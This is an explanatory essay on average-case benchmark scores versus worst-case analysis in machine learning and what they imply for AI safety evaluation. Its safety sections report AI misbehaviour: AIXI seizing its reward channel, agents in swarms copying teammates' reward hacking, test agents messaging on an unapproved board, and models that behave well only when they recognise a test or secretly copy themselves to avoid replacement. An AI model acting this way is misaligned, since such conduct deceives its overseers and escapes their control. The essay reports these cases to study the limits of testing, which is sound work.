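# Average-case benchmarks and worst-case analysis in machine learning, and their bearing on arguments about AI safety

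## What does it mean to judge a learning system by its average or by its worst case?

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Researchers mostly compare these programs by their average score on a shared set of test cases. But machine learning, statistics and optimization also include a lot of mathematics about the worst case. For example, researchers have proved guarantees for forecasters whose data an opponent picks. They have also studied how to make plans that survive errors in their inputs, publish statistics without exposing any single person, and make estimates that stay close to the truth after someone has corrupted part of the data.

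Some writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, make an argument that sounds similar. They say designers of an advanced system should assume that something, possibly the system itself, will find and exploit its flaws. One might expect this argument to persuade researchers who prove worst-case theorems. Whether it did, mainly between 2016 and 2022, and whether their reasons were good, depends a lot on which of several quite different meanings of "worst case" is used.

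### Average loss and the test set

A loss function is a rule that puts a number on how bad a single answer is. For a program that labels images, the simplest one is zero-one loss: 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Take a model f (a trained program), an input x and the correct answer y, and write the loss as ℓ(f(x), y). The expected loss is the average of this number over the whole population of cases, with each case weighted by how often it occurs:

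R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute that directly, because nobody has the whole population. So researchers hold back n cases from training, the test set, and average the loss on those:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With zero-one loss, the average loss is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus that share. On MNIST, an old collection of small images of handwritten digits, current methods get about 99.87% right.

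That figure comes from *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), which also gives three conditions for a test average to be a fair estimate of the expected loss. There must be enough test cases, and they must be independent of the models, so nobody may train a model on them. They must also be independent draws from a single distribution, meaning one fixed account of how likely each kind of case is. This last condition matters most here because expected loss is always relative to a distribution, so a change in the mix of cases can change the number even if the model stays the same.

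### Wald and the minimax criterion

The main alternative to averaging over cases is to minimize the maximum risk. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University who built a general theory of statistical decisions, introduced this principle in 1939, according to *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences. The entry also reports that scholars disagree about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

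One of Wald's illustrations is a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after inspecting only some of them. The buyer does not know what proportion of the lot is defective. Any rule for deciding, such as "reject if more than two of the twenty inspected items are bad", has an expected loss for each possible proportion, which Wald calls the rule's risk. Plotted against the proportion, a rule's risk forms a curve, and the curves of two sensible rules often cross.

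In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald sets out two ways to choose between them. If the buyer knows how probable each proportion is, the buyer can average the curve with those probabilities and take the rule with the lowest average (the Bayes solution). If not, the buyer can look at the highest point of each curve and take the rule whose highest point is lowest. This is the minimax criterion. In symbols, with F for the true state of the world and δ for the rule, the buyer picks δ to minimize

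max over F of r(F, δ)

The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It still involves averaging, because the risk r is itself an expected loss, averaged over which items the buyer happens to inspect. The rule takes the worst case only over the unknown state of the world.

Wald described the problem as a game in which Nature picks F, the experimenter picks δ, and the experimenter's loss is the risk. He knew this was a fiction, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" anyone's losses. Still, he cautiously suggested that an experimenter who knows nothing about Nature's choice could reasonably act as if Nature were hostile.

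### A worked example with two models

Two hypothetical models transcribe speech. Of the recordings they will transcribe, 95% are from speakers with a common accent (group 1) and 5% are from speakers with a rare one (group 2).

| | Group 1 (95%) | Group 2 (5%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 50% | 96.55% | 50% |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 94.75% | 90% |

A is 1.8 points more accurate on average, but B is 40 points more accurate on the worst group. If all errors are equally serious and the mix of speakers stays the same, a company that picks B accepts about 50% more errors overall (5.25 per hundred recordings against 3.45). If it picks A, speakers in group 2 get a wrong transcript half the time.

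The average also depends on the mix of groups. If p is the share of group 2, A scores 99 − 49p and B scores 95 − 5p. The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%, and above that share B has the better average too. A company that cannot tell whether group 2 will make up 5% or 15% of its users therefore cannot tell which model is better on average.

Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice on average for someone who holds the "least favorable" beliefs about the world. Here those beliefs put all the weight on group 2, so p is 1, and B wins 90 to 50. Picking by the worst group is therefore the same as picking by an average with the least favorable weights. Much of the disagreement over the two methods is about who gets to set the weights.

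If we take the worst case over single recordings instead of groups, both models have a worst-case loss of 1, because each gets at least one recording wrong. The criterion then cannot distinguish a decent model from a terrible one. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) make the general point in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that with zero-one loss, the maximum over a set of examples falls below 1 only if a model makes no errors on that set. A single bad example, such as a recording with the wrong transcript, is enough to make the maximum useless.

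They still defend the maximum, at least as a target for training, using the example of face detection. A program can learn from typical pictures that faces are oval and have eyes, a nose and a mouth, but it needs rarer pictures to learn what to do with a watermelon, which is oval and may seem to have eyes. If the rare cases are 5% of the data and the designer accepts 6% error, a model can fail on every rare case and still be within the accepted error rate.

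To test this, they trained a network on about 250,000 image crops with a method that keeps returning to the examples the network gets wrong. It made no training errors after 30 passes over the data, while ordinary training on the average loss still had 0.13% error after 14,000 passes. On fresh images the error rate was 0.14% with the first method and 0.35% with ordinary training, so training for the worst case improved the average as well. The set-up favoured this result, though, because the experimenters had first thrown out every image that a network of the same design, trained the ordinary way, labelled wrongly. That probably removed most of the bad examples that make the maximum fragile.

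### Between the mean and the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, falls between the average and the worst case. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) starts from a probability level β, often 0.95. The value at risk is the smallest amount such that, with probability β, losses do not exceed it. CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that amount, so when β is 0.95 it is roughly the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes.

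Suppose an investment has ten equally likely returns, of which one is −50 and the other nine are each 10. The worst fifth of the returns are −50 and 10, so CVaR over the worst fifth is their average, −20. Over the worst half it is −2. Over the worst tenth it is −50, the worst case, and over all ten returns it is 4, the mean. CVaR therefore lets people choose how pessimistic to be, rather than limiting them to the mean or the worst case.

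There is a technical wrinkle in this example. The 1999 definition assumes a smooth spread of losses with no jumps, and ten separate outcomes are nothing but jumps. An investor who averaged only the losses strictly beyond the threshold would get −50 here instead of −20. The same two authors extended the definition to such cases in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). In effect, the investor counts just enough of the outcomes that sit on the threshold to fill up the fifth. A formula from the first paper does this automatically:

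CVaR = min over α of { α + E[max(loss − α, 0)] / (1 − β) }

With β at 0.8, the minimum is at α = −10, since a return of 10 is a loss of −10. Only the bad outcome exceeds that loss. It does so by 60 with probability 0.1, so the expected excess is 6 and the formula gives a loss of −10 + 6/0.2 = 20. The expression in braces is also convex in α, which helps computation because any local minimum is the global one.

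In machine learning, one measure between the average and the worst case is the average of the k largest losses in a data set. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) compared it with the maximum loss and the plain average in small artificial tests. The maximum worked very well on cleanly separable data but was very sensitive to outliers. The plain average handled outliers better but sometimes misclassified examples close to the boundary between classes, especially when one class was much bigger than the other.

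CVaR does need losses that come in degrees. With zero-one loss over single recordings, each model's worst tenth contains all of its errors, so the error rates in that tenth are 34.5% for A and 52.5% for B, ten times the ordinary averages. A still has the lower error rate, and group 2's results are as hidden as they were in the average.

### Four questions about a worst-case claim

The two models compared differently on the worst group than on the worst single input. A claim about "the worst case" is therefore incomplete until its author answers four questions.

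1. **Over which set does the worst case range?** It might be groups, single inputs, whole distributions, or the possible values of a badly measured quantity. In optimization the usual name is the uncertainty set. If it is too large, every option looks equally hopeless, as with the single recordings.
2. **Who chooses the worst case?** Theorists call the chooser the adversary, even when nobody is there. In Wald's game it is Nature. In computer security it is a person with a motive.
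3. **What does the chooser know?** Suppose that a forecaster guesses heads or tails by secretly tossing a fair coin. An opponent who must commit before the toss can make the forecaster wrong only half the time on average. An opponent who sees the toss first can do it every time.
4. **What limits the chooser?** There may be a budget, for instance on how far the adversary may shift each pixel of an image. With no limit at all there is usually nothing to prove.

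For Wald, the set is a stated class of probability distributions. Nature can choose any distribution in that class, and each player in the game chooses knowing nothing about the other's choice.

### The worst-case framing of AI safety

The safety argument draws more on computer security than on statistics. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who also wrote most of the AI pages on the reference site Arbital. Arbital's article *AI safety mindset* opens with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's distinction between engineers, who think about how to make things work, and people with a "security mindset", who think about how to make them fail. Schneier's example is SmartWater, a liquid that marks valuables as belonging to a particular owner. He joked about painting his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and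 then calling the police.

Arbital contrasts a bridge builder, who needs to find one design that stays up, with a cryptographer, who needs a design that defeats every attack opponents can think of. The failure of all attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that the next one will fail. The cryptographer's problem has the same structure as minimax, with an outer search over designs and an inner search over attacks. This also explains why people in security take odd failures so seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that crashes a program as a security flaw, however unusual the circumstances.

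According to Arbital, a capable AI system resembles a codebreaker because it applies strong optimization to whatever criterion it has, which produces many of the same failures. The central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximizes the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter pictured the creators training the agent by controlling that signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get even more reward by seizing the channel from them. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition specifies. It is a misaligned optimizer, a system that competently pursues aims its designers did not intend.

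In another, less violent example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a drive to compress sensory data would lead an AI to do science and make art. It might do a little of both, but it would score highest by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key, so that data which looked random suddenly compresses to almost nothing. A designer who predicts that a criterion will lead to science is implicitly claiming that science scores higher than everything else in a very large set of possible behaviours.

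In a more recent and less speculative statement, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that mainstream research optimizes average performance, while research on alignment (making a system's objectives compatible with human values) has to bound worst-case outcomes. Hostile users, changed conditions or the system itself may trigger dangerous behaviour, and the system may also hide that behaviour during testing. Yet in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in only four. This is a rough indication, since the sample was small and only one person coded it.

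This worst-case framing is separate from the existential framing, the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone who doesn't believe that AI threatens humanity could still want a bank's software agent to withstand every attack and any odd behaviour of its own.

The answer to the second question, who chooses, is unusual here because the system under evaluation may itself be the adversary. Arbital treats this as a possibility to design against, since "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary". Even a misaligned optimizer differs from the hostile Nature of Wald's game. AIXI seeks reward and harms its programmers as a side effect of getting it. The other three answers are much less definite than in Wald's theory. The set is everything the system could do, which nobody has listed. The system may know how its designers test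 it. Apart from any restrictions the designers manage to impose, the limit is the system's own ability to find a plan, which is hard for less capable designers to estimate.

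## How did average benchmark scores become the field's measure of progress?

Since the late 1980s, machine learning researchers have organized most of their work around benchmarks, which are shared data sets with an agreed way of scoring programs on them. The first benchmark appeared about thirty years earlier. A benchmark can be as simple as ten thousand images and a count of how many a program gets wrong. Such a count is easy to make, even though nobody can list everything an advanced AI system might do.

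### From punch cards to ImageNet

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were working on programs to read handwritten letters and numbers, and each tested its method on its own data. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then scanned the 1,800 characters onto punch cards and tried other people's methods on them. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a method by Bledsoe and Browning with a reported accuracy of 78.4% got 19.6% on Highleyman's characters.

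Bledsoe asked for the cards and ran his own experiment, training on 40 of the writers and testing on the other ten. This is probably the first documented split into training and test data. Highleyman then offered copies to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He described the data as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

The practice spread because of funding. In the 1960s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and the results fell far short of the promises. John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that the researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Much of the funding ended in the 1970s. DARPA returned in 1986 with a speech recognition programme. Its manager, Charles Wayne, had everyone work on the same defined task with the same data, and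 a government standards body, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the results. This became known as the common task method.

At first, researchers complained that the programme's tests were like being back in first grade, and sceptics in government said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. But the textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes Kenneth Church, a language researcher, who thought the programme got its funding because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and kept it because funders could watch the numbers improve. Church also noticed that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour.

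The programme's best-known data set was TIMIT, which came out on CD-ROM in 1988. It holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. About 92% were white and 70% were men. The makers recorded some people with foreign accents but left those recordings off the disc. In the earlier example of two transcription models, this would mean giving the rare-accent group a weight of zero.

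In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It released about 100 million ratings and held back three million more. Half of those fed a public leaderboard and the other half decided the winner. *Datasets* counts 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. The winning team combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used the result, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy wasn't worth the work. By 2009 the company was also streaming films and could learn more from what people watched than from the stars they gave. (Researchers had meanwhile identified some of the customers in the data, which put an end to plans for a second contest.)

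ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, did the most to make average benchmark scores the field's measure of progress. Its yearly competition ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin, and much of the field moved to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

### Why the score is nearly always a mean

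In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) lists the parts of a benchmark challenge: a public data set, a task with a numerical measure of performance, competitors, and a public leaderboard. Competitors can use the training data however they like, but only performance on the held-out test data counts.

The measure could be many things, but an average is cheap, since it only takes counting mistakes, and it allows comparison between programs that have nothing else in common. It is also statistically stable. Suppose someone picks a model f without having seen the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ

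|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 test cases and δ at 5%, the measured error rate has at least a 95% chance of being within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, for any model and any distribution. For k models, the 2 inside the bound's logarithm becomes 2k, so the measured error rates of 10,000 models fixed in advance are all within about 2.5 points of their true values, with the same probability. The bound assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, as most learning theory already did.

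A worst-group score is harder to estimate precisely. If 5% of the 10,000 cases belong to the smaller group, its score is based on only 500 cases, and the same bound widens to about 6 points. Someone also has to define the groups.

Average scores are also useful for hourly testing because they register small improvements. If a change to a program fixes a dozen more images than it breaks, the researcher will see the average error fall that afternoon. The worst-case error over single images would have stayed at 1 for years while the programs steadily improved, because it equals 1 whenever a program misclassifies any image.

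### The case for benchmarks

Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks "frictionless reproducibility" explains recent AI progress better than any particular algorithm does. He means that when a field shares its data and code and has common challenges, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes and start changing it. With only two of the three, progress is slower. The Netflix contest had data and a score but no general sharing of code, and much of computational science has data and code but no common score. Donoho suggests that if neural networks had not won in 2012, some other method could have filled the same role given the same investment. He presents this as an opinion, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

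He also uses the argument against talk of "AI Doom", which he thinks comes partly from outsiders mistaking a well-organized field's steady output for a mysterious new power. The argument is a reasonable explanation of why progress has been fast, but it has much less bearing on whether the resulting systems are safe.

*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists 16 discussions that the journal printed with the article. One was by Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who largely agrees with it. In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) goes further than the article, saying that nobody would have built anything if machine learning had followed the advice of classical statistics, with its significance tests and error bars. He thinks systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and that a reader who doubts a result can try the code. The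 only rule he wants is a stronger norm of open code, data and models. He was replying to Jessica Hullman, who worried that uncertainty would stay an afterthought without some requirement. His answer is strongest where the code is open, and he grants that the companies building language models may be giving up on publishing.

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is a more ambivalent defender of benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) begins with the critics' charges, including narrow research, gaming, and scores that don't carry over to the real world. In an essay for the institute, he accepts them all and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". On his account, benchmarks produce rankings of models, and these rankings hold up on new data even though the scores don't.

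### Why reused test sets held up

Hoeffding's bound no longer applies once people choose their models by looking at test scores. A 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart called this "training on the testing data". A standard text from 2017 still says that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault", but researchers put their test sets on the internet.

In theory, reusing a test set can inflate scores severely. Suppose someone submits 1,000 programs that guess at random on a yes-or-no task with 10,000 test cases. The best of them will score about 51.6%, close to its true accuracy of 50%. But if the same person combines every program that scored above 50% by majority vote, their small leads on these particular cases add up. The combined program scores about 57% on the test set, yet its accuracy on new cases is still 50%. With k submissions and n test cases, this method inflates the score by an amount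 that grows like √(k/n), whereas the error for models fixed in advance grows only like √(log k / n). When k is about as large as n, the theory no longer gives a useful limit on how far a test score can be from true accuracy.

This is a worst-case analysis in which the adversary is the analyst, who sees every earlier score and may use any strategy. Researchers evaluate models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times, so the theory could not rule out that a decade of ImageNet results was mostly noise.

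For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They used the same sources as the original makers and gave labellers the same instructions. Then they ran a large set of old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, old → new |
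|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (a method without deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop is equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed, and the later models' lead grew. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each ImageNet point to about 1.1. The lead should have shrunk if the later models' gains had come from quirks of the old test images.

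Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. Chance is too small to explain the drop, since a sample of 10,000 images gives a margin of about one point. Overfitting to the old test set doesn't fit the pattern, although the experiment can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount. For ImageNet, the researchers knew what share of workers had picked each image as an example of its category. A test set made of the images that workers picked most often gave accuracies about 2 points above the original, while one that matched the original's shares gave accuracies about 12 points below. A detail of data cleaning therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best neural networks that came after AlexNet.

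Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching introduced a bias. After they remeasured the workers' choices and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This makes the drop less alarming and gives no reason to doubt the ranking.

Other checks mostly agree. Miller's *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022) found no sign of overfitting on a rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Hardt's group went further and made ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they retrained the well-known models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

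The evidence from Kaggle, a platform that hosts prize competitions, is more mixed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study by Roelofs and colleagues in which public leaderboards predicted the final, private rankings very well. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which public and private scores differed widely, but some of these were chosen because they had the largest gaps, so both papers can be right. Overfitting happens on Kaggle, but apparently not in most competitions.

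One possible explanation for the good results comes from an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The voting trick then fails because the cheat never learns which guessers were slightly above 50%. Blum and Hardt pointed out that researchers may follow a similar rule unintentionally, since a model that doesn't beat the record rarely gets published. Another possible explanation is that the models resemble one another. If they mostly fail on the same images, a thousand models offer far fewer than a thousand chances to overfit. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring either explanation. Recht's later remark that statistics doesn't explain the method's success "at all" therefore seems a bit strong, but nobody has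 a full explanation.

The worst-case theorem showed that reusing a test set could make its scores badly misleading. Image recognition researchers reused their test sets for a decade, against standard advice, and their classifiers kept getting better. The theorem was still correct, but it covers an analyst who is trying to fool the test, and most researchers were only trying to build a better classifier.

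### Who chooses what goes into the average?

Many newer benchmarks average over tasks as well as cases, so their designers must also choose how to weight the tasks, and they often weight them equally. Suppose model A scores 90, 70 and 50 on three tasks and model B scores 80, 68 and 65. B has the higher average, 71 to 70, but without the third task A leads by 80 to 74. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues named this problem in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), which examines how the leading models change with the subset of tasks, using SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, among other examples.

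When popular benchmarks average ranks instead of scores, adding weak models can change the order at the top, as Hardt warns in his essay. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five. A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add a model C that comes last on those three tasks but lands between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B leads even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt takes this to be a general trade-off, in which more varied tasks make a ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

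A few institutions also have a lot of influence over which data sets researchers use. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer data sets, many of them from a small number of elite institutions. According to Orr and Kang, Koch's group also found that over 70% of the benchmark data sets in prominent computer vision papers were originally made for a different domain.

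Benchmark scores raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability it is named after. Even an unbiased estimate of a program's error rate on ImageNet measures only how well it classifies an unusual set of photographs, many of them of dogs. Freiesleben and Zezulka note how much now depends on such scores. They borrow Hardt's phrase, the "iron rule" of machine learning, for the norm that a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the record on a benchmark.

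Language models have made this harder. Their developers train them on vast amounts of web text, which may include the test questions or something close to them. Orr and Kang mention a widely used training collection that contained test examples from GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Hardt compares such a model to a student who has crammed for the exam, and suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test. Models are also catching up with the people who grade them, and using one model to judge another introduces the judge's biases. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

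The reassuring results on test-set reuse may not carry over either. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. With 100 tasks, Hoeffding's bound on the error is about 14 percentage points even for a single model chosen without using the test scores. The theory gives no guarantee when there are a hundred times more scores than tasks. This doesn't show that anyone overfit, but ImageNet's reassuring results came from much larger test sets and a narrower family of models.

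Despite these problems, leaderboards settle arguments in machine learning as little else does. *Datasets* observes that many prominent findings bypass peer review, and that a team with a record-setting system for translating Chinese into English may point out that none of its members speaks Chinese. This helps their case because it suggests that they didn't tailor the method to the language. A number persuades people if a stranger can reproduce it and then try to beat it. That standard puts theorems that improve no score at a disadvantage, along with warnings about systems nobody has built yet. Researchers had some reason to be wary of such warnings, because their field had won back its funding by giving up promises that weren't tied to scores.

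## What can an average score show about rare, catastrophic failures?

AI companies also base many of their safety claims on test scores. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Evals are tests of how a model behaves. Their scores help measure failures that happen often, but a test of ordinary size will usually miss rare failures, including some that would be catastrophic even once. The developer must then decide how much it proves that the test found none.

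### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with a fixed probability p each time someone runs it, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean test would take a lot of luck, so a tester can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

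The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one expected failure in ten million uses, a developer would need 30 million clean runs.

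This is still far better than the general bound from the previous section. With 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality leaves a margin of about 4 percentage points, because it must hold for any error rate.

### How the assumptions can fail

The runs in a test are often not independent. Benchmark makers tend to write a few templates and then vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts without a failure then provide about as much evidence as 290 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats the size of this correction as rough, but positive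 correlation within families certainly raises the bound.

AI agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among those that saw the checker accept a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who tests agents one at a time would therefore see little cheating, but that result wouldn't apply to teams.

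Test runs that are meant to be independent may not stay that way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Counting them as 1,200 independent runs would have been a serious error.

The rule of three also assumes that the test has the same mix of cases as real use. If it doesn't, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all come from a kind of request that is common in use but missing from the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a benchmark resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only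 ordinary users. Real attackers may write prompts much more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

The mismatch may be larger for agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask a language model what it would do. In one of their examples, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent actually in that position would see a long stream of lunch plans, office chat and fire safety documents, with the news of its replacement somewhere in an email. Nobody would ask it a question, and it could act with real tools. They concede that it is still an open empirical question whether answers predict actions.

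A system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test violates the same assumption more severely. Suppose it recognizes 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but otherwise fails with probability p. Its failure rate in testing is then p/100, so 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a p of 30%. If it recognizes every test, no number of clean runs puts an upper limit on p. Training can cause a related problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

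### How far can a clean result shift belief?

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compares two hypotheses about a model. On the worse one it produces harmful output at a rate p, and on the better one at half that rate. The probability of a clean test under the worse hypothesis, divided by its probability under the better one, is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

The new odds on the worse hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by Λ. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely and p is 1%, a clean run on AdvBench lowers the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50% to about 7%. A clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, so the probability falls only to about 44% if p is 0.1%, and to 49% if p is 0.01%.

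Kaur calls the largest shift that a single result can produce, within a fixed testing budget, the test's evidential ceiling. The formula also works in reverse, giving the number of clean runs for a shift of a chosen size:

| Odds on the worse hypothesis fall by a factor of | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
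| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If 100,000 runs is the practical limit, a result with no failures can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe once p is below about one in 70,000. Kaur doesn't say which dangers are that rare, since nobody has measured the rates for dangers such as help with biological weapons. How much the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. Someone who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay should want evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of 100.

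The calculation is partly a defence of benchmarks. AdvBench is large enough for a tenfold shift at a 1% rate, so Kaur thinks critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected. Kaur adds that at this rate a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This is less striking than it sounds because a single harmful output is also evidence for the better hypothesis, which predicts two or three in 520 prompts, while the worse one predicts about five.

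Skilled attackers can provide as much evidence about rare failures as thousands of benchmark prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, would break a dangerous model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. Doing the same with a benchmark would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break an acceptable model in 90% of its campaigns, its failure is no evidence either way. To estimate its success rate against dangerous models, the team has to try its method on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

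### Better benchmarks, or different norms?

Kaur's arithmetic rests on the assumption that a benchmark counts the right harms. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already understood, for instance with a fixed list of prompts for getting around a model's safeguards. Only two looked for wholly unforeseen problems. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass-or-fail rate. Just 36 graded harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

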